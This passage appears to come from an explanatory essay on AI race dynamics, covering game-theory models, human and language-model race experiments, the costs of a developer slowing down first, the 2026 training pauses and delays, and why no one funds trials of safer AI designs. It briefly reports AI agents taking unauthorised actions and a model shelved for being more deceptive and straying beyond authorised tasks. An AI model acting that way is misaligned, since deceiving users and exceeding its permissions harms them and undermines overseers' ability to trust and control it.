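These results suggest that the race is not always a prisoner's dilemma. It is one if the danger is small compared with the gain from getting ahead, or if cheating goes unnoticed for long enough. If developers believe their own warnings of catastrophe and can see what their rivals are doing, the race is closer to a stag hunt. The models don't measure the danger or the gain, so they can't show which game fits today's companies.

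### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

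Only the winner then risked a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Mutual restraint was therefore much better for both in the two riskier groups. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units even in the 90% group.

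In their preregistration, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group.

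The figure for the 10% group was higher, at 64.0%, but the researchers added this group after seeing the first results. It also had a different mix of nationalities, with about 69% South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the two groups' figures was not statistically significant in the analyses that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. But it fits the idea that many people hold back only while their rival does, which is how players need to behave for pacing to last.

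The evidence that people take risks when they fall behind is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and this result was barely significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who had chosen Safe, being ahead did not make the next choice safer.

### The same race with language models

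*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. The human players chose it 56% of the time.

The models' choices also depended on different things. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for both human players and Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended mostly on whether it was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk far more than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

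These models are not reliable stand-ins for company executives. Among the models that the researchers tested with different personalities, telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive rather than a cautious one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

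Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of OpenAI's smaller models. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. They describe all their findings as exploratory.

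### Private risk and shared catastrophe

In both studies, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, so the game is a reasonable model of a company that rushes out a faulty product and loses its investment. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference in the experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that a bigger private penalty would slow such a race much. But the players had only a few pounds at stake and could not talk to each other.

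The game is a poor model of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down because a disaster would end its profits, and its rival has the same reason to slow down. Players in the experiment have no such shared interest, so it can't show whether fear of a common disaster would make restraint last.

It isn't clear whether people would be more careful if the risk were shared. They would have a new reason to hold back, because their restraint might persuade their rival to do the same, which would protect them both. But a player who expected the rival to be reckless anyway might see little point in being careful. A better test would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, and compare pairs who see each other's moves immediately with pairs who find out several rounds later.

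## What does a developer lose by slowing down first, and do rivals follow?

The players in those experiments chose at the same time, but a company usually has to slow down before it knows what its rivals will do, and it bears the losses while it waits. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They said that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. How much that pressure matters depends on what the company would give up and how its rivals would respond.

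### What going first costs

A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. How soon it loses them depends on what it delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Its current models stayed on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic will lose sales only if the delay leaves it without a model that can compete with a rival's next one. Holding back a finished model costs more up front. Anthropic is also doing this by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

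Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This doesn't prove that the market rewards restraint, because some investors may have been buying on rumours of a code-breaking discovery at Anthropic. Those rumours had spread over the same weekend, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

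A company that slows down may also fall behind its rivals. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By a rough estimate from Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to 31%, which lowers its expected payoff by about 3% before counting any benefit from lower risk.

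Slowing down takes people away from the work that wins customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company that slows down may lose engineers who prefer to work at whichever lab is moving fastest. But a company can also lose people by going too fast, as Anthropic did when Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September.

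The effect on a company's influence is harder to predict. Governments listen most to the developers with the best models, so a company that falls behind may have less say over later rules. But lawmakers who want a workable rule often start from something a company already does. If they make the first mover's practice compulsory, its rivals have to spend money on changes that it has already made.

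### Do rivals slow down in the models?

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one lab can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

In a simpler example, two labs each divide their resources between speed and safety. A lab's chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to its speed. The probability that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of resources the winner spent on speed. A safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives each lab a payoff of −1.

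| | Lab A's speed | Lab B's speed | Risk of catastrophe | Lab A's payoff | Lab B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lab A commits to 10%, Lab B responds | 10% | 15% | 13% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Lab A commits to 10%, Lab B ignores it | 10% | 20% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Lab B slows down because Lab A's restraint has made Lab B the likely winner. A lab's carelessness matters only if that lab wins, so Lab B now has more reason to be careful. Lab A also gains slightly, though far less than Lab B. But Lab A has to make a binding commitment to its slower pace, because once Lab B has slowed to 15%, Lab A would do better by going back up to 18%. If Lab B expects that, it will be less willing to slow down.

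Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, each lab has a stake, such as its existing business, that it keeps even if a rival wins the prize. When one lab slows down a little, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, an extra month of head start also improves a rival's odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up.

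The first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's other stake, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the other stake, and with four, more than 8 times. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times the other stake, so rivals don't respond to a small restraint.

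Rivals do respond to a large cut. In the table, all three labs start with 50% of their computing on capability research and a 75% risk of catastrophe. One lab then cuts its share. The changes in payoff are approximate and follow from Gan's formulas.

| Restrained lab's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if a common rule binds all three | Restrained lab's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
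|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −1% | +40% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −3% | +60% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −21% | +110% |

A lab that limits itself alone achieves only 27–30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. If it cut its share to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 61%, so the rivals' response removes only another 4 percentage points.

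The restrained lab loses little overall from a moderate cut. With a 10% cut, it finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from 33% to 19%. But the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe rises from 25% to 32%, which makes up for nearly all of the loss. This would not hold if the danger were much lower, since the lab would give up a similar chance of the prize for less protection. Nor would it hold for a lab that resents its rivals' success, because the restraint helps them far more than it hurts the lab.

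The answers differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger arises. In the two-lab example, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so the likely winner has to take its own safety more seriously. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, whoever wins. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a lab that gives up speed also has more resources for safety, whereas in Gan's model the freed computing goes to customers.

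The labs in Gan's model also choose one speed and keep it for the whole takeoff period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can watch each other and change course, so a leader could test its rival's intentions by giving up about 4% of its value. Even so, a leader already above the safety threshold may race a little longer before it pauses. Real developers can change course too, but they know less about their rivals than the labs in that model do.

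### Leading by example in the laboratory

Economists have tested first moves in public goods experiments. Typically, each member of a group of four can keep a token or put it into a fund that pays 0.4 tokens to everyone, so a member who gives a token loses 0.6. If one member gives first and the others see it, the leader breaks even when the other three each give half as much, since their gifts return 3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, to the leader. With only two followers, each would have to give 75% as much.

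Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked people how much they would give for each amount that others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, though usually not quite as much as the others did. About 30% gave nothing, whatever others gave. A leader with three followers drawn from this mix of people could expect to roughly break even or lose a little.

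In *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2007), Güth, Levati, Sutter and colleagues had one member of each group contribute to a shared fund before the rest. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, especially if the leader could exclude other members. Groups with leaders also did much better, but when groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority managed it. One possible reason is that everyone receives the same amount from the fund, so a leader who gives more than the followers always ends up with less than they do.

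Slowing down is more like the choice people faced in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), where they could make investments that paid them but harmed the rest of the group. Followers put a modest 13% less into these investments when a leader set a good example than when there was no leader.

*Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) examines why people follow a leader. Going first raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew how much contributions were worth, but it did not raise contributions when both players knew. This suggests that followers were learning from the leader's choice more than they were returning a favor. A developer knows more about its unreleased models than its rivals do, so a delay could persuade them that the danger is greater than they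 had thought. But they will learn little if the developer gives up so little by delaying that it could be doing so for show.

These experiments probably overstate how closely AI developers would match one another's restraint, because the participants were not competing. A follower who kept a token took nothing from the leader, but a lab that continues when its rival stops can take the rival's customers.

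### The race to the top

Amodei thinks rivals will follow for a different reason. They compete for staff, customers and a good name. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as making safety something AI companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, explains how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

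The essay's main example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This would turn a safety practice into one of the joint products described earlier, with a private benefit for the company that adopts it. Rivals would then copy the practice even if they didn't care about safety. But Amodei gives no figures, and his account favors his own company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

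Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company sets a more powerful example when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, the better practices don't justify the faster race, particularly since Amodei accepts that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

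Some outside evidence suggests that companies copy each other. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence. The British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the nonprofit now called METR was promoting such policies to the whole industry.

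The use of embedded evaluators spread even faster. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026. By the end of that month, six companies had signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The timing is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but incidents that summer had also given every developer a reason to accept more scrutiny.

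Companies can also follow each other in lowering safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

None of this shows that rivals will copy a slowdown. The safety frameworks hold a model back only when the company's own tests find a danger it can't manage, and evaluators don't limit speed at all, so a company can adopt either without immediately falling behind. But if a rival slows down, a company gains ground by not copying it.

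### The pauses and delays of 2026

In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic did not pause on its own. Within days it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

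Both companies paused some training that summer, after AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic was the second to reveal this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and its pause lasted several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Product teams also stopped developing new features. One company's pause may have made the other's easier, but neither needed an example to follow because each had its own incidents to deal with.

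In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* account that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, weeks after the planned launch. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, and a company might withhold it to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. The decision is therefore little evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous only to outsiders.

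Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it.

These steps would slow AI development only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. At the racing speed in Gan's model, a delay of that length at one of three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points.

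The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff period. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent support for Lifland's estimate. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

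Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. According to ABC News, METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, which supports the comparison.

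The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses it. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. If the reassigned staff find a serious flaw before training starts, the delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days of slower progress. Otherwise, it will have done little for safety and may still cost Anthropic up to six weeks of sales from its next model.

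Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, so its rivals have barely had time to respond. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without losing much ground, and its restraint was partly a response to OpenAI's slowdown.

### Can anyone tell restraint from self-interest?

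The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that nobody can read Amodei's call for a slowdown neutrally, because whether people see responsible leadership or salesmanship in it depends on whether they trust Amodei. Karpf believes the concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone, and that the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

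The November delay came after Karpf's article, but people can read it both ways too. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. The jump in the share price also makes it harder to call the delay a sacrifice.

One reply is that a company's motive doesn't matter, because the race to the top is supposed to run on self-interest, and a practice that pays for itself is more likely to last than one that depends on a chief executive's conscience. This is a good defence of embedded evaluators or published safety methods, but a weaker one of a slowdown, because the hardest steps help everyone but hurt the company that takes them. For those steps, rivals and governments need to know whether the company will continue once restraint becomes expensive.

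Anthropic's past conduct is the best guide to what it would do, and the evidence is mixed. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. Karpf's point that Anthropic can change its mind is harder to answer, because in the models, rivals slowed down in response only after a lab had bound itself.

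If Anthropic waited past January while a rival launched a better model, the delay would be hard to explain as marketing. If training starts on schedule, both readings will remain possible, unless Anthropic's embedded evaluators can confirm how it used its chips and staff in the meantime.

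## Why does each party wait for someone else to try a new and possibly better system?

A developer that slows down first may lose its lead, whereas one that tests a new kind of system first pays for a trial whose result its rivals learn for free. The first hospital to try a new treatment and the first city to try a new voting method are in much the same position.

### A good trial that nobody runs

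Suppose two firms could each test a new way of building AI. A trial costs 4, and both firms see the result. The method is worth 10 to each firm if it works, whoever ran the trial, and nothing if it doesn't.

If the method has a 30% chance of working, a firm that runs the trial can expect to lose 1 (0.3 × 10 − 4), while the two firms together can expect to gain 2 (0.3 × 20 − 4). The trial is worthwhile, but neither firm will pay for it. The same happens at any chance of success between 20% and 40%. With five firms the range would be 8% to 40%, so more worthwhile trials go unrun when a method could help more firms.

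At a 50% chance of success, the firms are in the game of chicken from the first section, with an uncertain prize.

| | Firm B tries | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tries | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Firm A waits | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both firms use the same strategy, each tries with probability 0.2 in equilibrium, because waiting is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as trying. The chance that neither tries is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. This chance rises to 72% with three firms and 76% with five.

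The first trial can be years away even when a firm that waits today can still try tomorrow. Suppose two firms can start a trial at any time and discount the future at 10% a year. By waiting a year, a firm loses about 0.1, a tenth of what it would get by trying now, but it saves 4 if the other firm goes first. The expected loss and saving balance when each firm has about a 2.5% chance of starting in any given year, so the first trial takes place after 20 years on average. The wait is shorter if the firms are more impatient. At a discount rate of 100% a year, which might suit a field where methods quickly go out of date, it averages two years.

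### When to give up on a new method

Real trials can last for years, and the evidence comes in gradually. Economists study such trials with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose quality the player can learn only by using it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the problem to many players who learn from one another's results.

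They found two opposing effects. Players free-ride, because they can leave the risky option to others and still learn about it. But each player also has a reason to experiment more, called the "encouragement effect". If a player's early results are good, others will start experimenting sooner, and the first player can then learn from them.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) works out exactly when the trials stop in a simpler version of the problem. In one example, health authorities must decide what share of patients to give a new drug. The drug occasionally produces a striking success if it is good, and never does if it is bad. Each month without a success therefore makes every authority more pessimistic, while the first success proves that the drug is good.

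Let *s* be what the safe option earns per year and *g* what a good risky option earns on average. Let *μ* be the discount rate divided by the yearly rate at which a good option produces successes. If *N* players cooperate, they should keep trying until their confidence that the risky option is good falls to

*p*\* = *μs* / ((*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*)

The cut-off that is best for the group falls as the number of players rises, because each success helps more people. But in the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they stop trying the new system at the cut-off for a single player, however many there are.

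Suppose each lab's old method earns 1 a year and a good new method would earn 2, with one success every five years on average. The labs discount the future at 10% a year, so *μ* is 0.5, and they start out 50% confident that the new method is good.

| Who decides | Confidence at which trials stop | Years of lab effort without a success | Chance of abandoning a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, or any number acting separately | 25% | 5.5 | 33% |
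| Two labs cooperating | 17% | 8.0 | 20% |
| Five labs cooperating | 8% | 12.0 | 9% |

Free riding also slows work on the new method before that work stops. A lone lab would put all its effort into the method until its confidence fell to 25%. Two labs acting separately start to hold back sooner, when their confidence falls to 43%, and five labs do so at 48%.

Labs can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues describe equilibria in which one of two players experiments for a while as the other watches, and then they swap. The more evenly they share the experimenting, the faster they learn. But if there is a last turn, whoever takes it has no reason to continue past the point where a lone player would stop. Players can get close to the right amount of experimentation only through an endless series of ever smaller turns, and even then they learn too slowly.

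This version has no encouragement effect, because a pioneer can encourage others only by succeeding, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. AI safety methods seem closer to Bolton and Harris's version, because one good result would not show that a method stays safe as models become more capable. A lab that went first would still want to see what others found. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) reaches an even more hopeful result. In its model, shared discoveries speed up later ones, which gives everyone more reason to explore and can substantially reduce free riding.

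In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people play Keller and colleagues' version of the game in groups of two or three. In some groups, the risky option was equally good for everyone, so players could learn from each other's results. In the control groups, each player's risky option had its own quality, so a partner's results didn't help a player judge it.

In situations where the theory predicts free riding, members of pairs chose the risky option 50.5% of the time when they could learn from their partner and 77.6% of the time when they couldn't. Groups of three behaved in almost the same way. Players who could learn from each other were also more likely to leave one person experimenting alone.

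Free riding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when players were confident and trying was clearly best, those in pairs that could learn from each other tried only 67.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% in control pairs. Free riding also didn't outweigh the benefit of sharing results. Average earnings were about 20% higher than in the control condition for pairs, though this difference was only marginally significant, and about 45% higher for groups of three. Keeping results private would therefore be a poor solution, at least where the players aren't competitors.

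### Waiting for company

Some systems are worth little until other people use them too, so a firm may wait to switch even if it is sure the new system is better.

Suppose two firms share an old technical standard that is worth 5 to each. A new standard would be worth 8 to each if both adopted it, but only 2 to a firm that adopted it alone. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms with identical preferences and full information will both switch in this situation, because the first to switch knows the other will follow.

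Each firm may wait because it doesn't know what the other wants. In the example, a firm should switch first only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to follow. If each puts the chance at 40%, both keep the old standard, even if each would have followed the other. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". Talking solves the problem when both firms want to switch, but it can make inertia worse when they want different things.

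AI developers share some standards of this kind. Their chips, software and engineering habits suit one broad family of models. The first lab to adopt a very different design would have to build many of its own tools, while the tenth could probably buy them.

Firms can also move too early. *Seeking Harmony Amidst Diversity* (Chen and Ishida, 2011) models two people who gain only if they back the same project. Each can commit at once or wait to see what the other does. People with strong preferences tend to commit early to pull the other person along, and the two may end up committed to different projects. In many cases, a charge on early movers helps prevent this. Rewarding early movers works better when people broadly agree on the project but differ in how much they would gain, because then too many of them wait. Developers are closer to this second case if they would accept any good safety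 standard, and closer to the first if each wants its own method to become the standard.

### Who pays for leaving a bad norm

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested what happens when a shared habit no longer suits a group. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, a computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green.

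*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), an earlier draft by the same economists, gives the payoffs. A player got 30 for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for choosing the other. Everyone preferred blue at first, but in each later round, anyone who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of changing their preference to green for good. Most of the group could be expected to prefer green by round 8, and nearly everyone by round 31, the last. The players knew the payoffs, the odds of switching and how the group's preferences were likely to change.

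Two players who chose different colours were both penalised, and each player's penalty grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour. Someone who chose green alone gained 10 and lost 76. If a share *q* of the group chooses green, the expected penalty is 76(1 − *q*)² for choosing green and 76*q*² for choosing blue. The difference, 76(1 − 2*q*), falls to 10 when *q* is about 43%, so the rest of the group had no reason to switch to green until about that share had done so.

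None of the six groups with these payoffs changed, although by the end nearly everyone in them wanted to. The economists then varied the conditions, using six groups for each.

| Condition | Groups that changed |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0 |
| Bigger gain from green, which lowers the tipping point to 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty, which lowers it to 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 1 |
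| Faster news of what others chose | 1 |
| Groups of 10 | 3 |
| Reward for early movers | 3 |
| Information about what people in other groups preferred | 4 |
| Opinion poll in round 14 | 5 |

Most people who started a change earned less as a result. Even when the group did move to green, the large majority of those who started the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming, which suggests that some of them weren't motivated by money. It would be risky to rely on that kind of motivation in companies that answer to investors.

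The reward went to the four people who had spent longest on the colour that eventually won. It produced pioneers in every group, but often too few followers. In the groups that failed to change, players earned less on average than those who had never been offered a reward. The poll did better because it told people how many others wanted to move, but players who preferred green still voted for it only 67% of the time. Players allowed to set the penalty raised it over time, even after they had come to prefer green, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

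Andreoni and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people moved to the better of two technologies after starting on the worse one, and they note that economists dispute how often real markets get locked in to a worse one. Their own experiment also set a severe penalty for switching alone, more than seven times the possible gain.

The two causes of waiting call for different remedies. If firms lack only information about the new system, funding one firm to try it first is enough. If they need others to switch too, funding one firm may achieve nothing, and they need a way to move together. One option is an assurance contract, in which each firm's promise to switch binds only if enough others promise too.

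### States and organisations as laboratories

In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis praised federalism because a single "courageous" state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. But that state suffers the consequences if the experiment fails, while the other states can copy it if it succeeds. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, questioned whether federalism promotes innovation, since politicians who want to be re-elected have good reason to avoid the risk.

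Having more states may increase free riding, but it may also increase the variety of policies tried. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* points out that a local government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. Governments that want to use each other's results can therefore end up trying different policies. A central government can get some of the same variety by trying different policies in different regions, without waiting for a volunteer.

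In *Best cause*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues that the worst gap in developing new institutions comes in the middle of the process. Academics get credit for inventing institutions, proving theorems about them and testing them in simple experiments. Businesses will take up an idea that already mostly works, especially if they can own part of it. But almost nobody pays for the trial and error in between, when a real organisation has to find out which version of an elegant idea works with its staff and habits. Charities could pay, but Hanson thinks their donors either don't see the point or expect that the people they want to impress won't see it.

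Hanson has long promoted decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen if an organisation chose a particular option. He reports that there is plenty of money for abstract research and that plenty of businesses are ready to use proven methods, but that few organisations are willing to put up with the disruption of early trials.

Hanson is not neutral about decision markets, and organisations may reject them because they expect poor results. Some donors do fund this middle stage. A commenter on the post mentioned the Center for Election Science, which campaigned for Fargo, North Dakota, to adopt approval voting, where voters can support as many candidates as they like. Coefficient Giving then helped pay to bring approval voting to other cities.

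### Who tries a safer kind of AI?

Some researchers have proposed AI designs that could be safer than today's but were unproven at the time. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would come up with theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers were. Developers could also use it to check an AI agent's planned actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

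Others want systems with formal safety guarantees. These need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system will comply, or at least proves an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

Donors and a government paid for the early work on both. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30m from philanthropists. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds risky research, set aside £59m for Safeguarded AI, a programme on formal guarantees. These funders don't need to own the result, and they have no product that the trial would delay.

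A frontier developer has much less reason to fund the Scientist AI. It would have to take chips and engineers away from a kind of model it already knows how to sell. If the Scientist AI worked, the developer would own a system that doesn't act by itself, while many customers want agents that do. Its rivals could also build their own version.

The two sums together would have covered about one day of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is too little to fund a frontier-scale trial, but it can fund pilots, which may be enough to persuade a company to run the larger trial itself.

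Suppose the method with a 30% chance of working can be tested in a pilot that costs 0.5. A method that works always passes the pilot, and one that doesn't work passes half the time. After a pass, the chance that the method works is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46%, and a firm that runs the full trial can expect a profit of about 0.6. But a firm that also had to pay for the pilot would expect to lose 0.1 overall, so it wouldn't run the pilot. A donor who pays for the pilot can therefore lead a firm to run a trial that costs eight times as much.

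This works only if the pilot is informative. If 80% of bad methods pass it, a pass raises the chance of success only to 35%, and no firm will run the full trial alone. This is a concern with AI because methods that do well on small models don't always do well on large ones. Even after a convincing pilot, two firms may still wait for each other.

Companies may also decline to test new designs because they doubt the designs would work. A user could turn a system that only makes predictions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Formal guarantees are only as reliable as the model of the world behind them, and nobody knows how to write down everything that counts as harm. A developer isn't free-riding if it declines to test a design that it thinks has a 5% chance of working.

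An outside funder could help tell these explanations apart by offering to pay for a developer's full-scale trial, including the value of the chips and staff time. If the developer accepts, the cost of going first was probably the obstacle. If it refuses, it probably doubts the design or doesn't want what the design would produce.

### What a pioneer can keep

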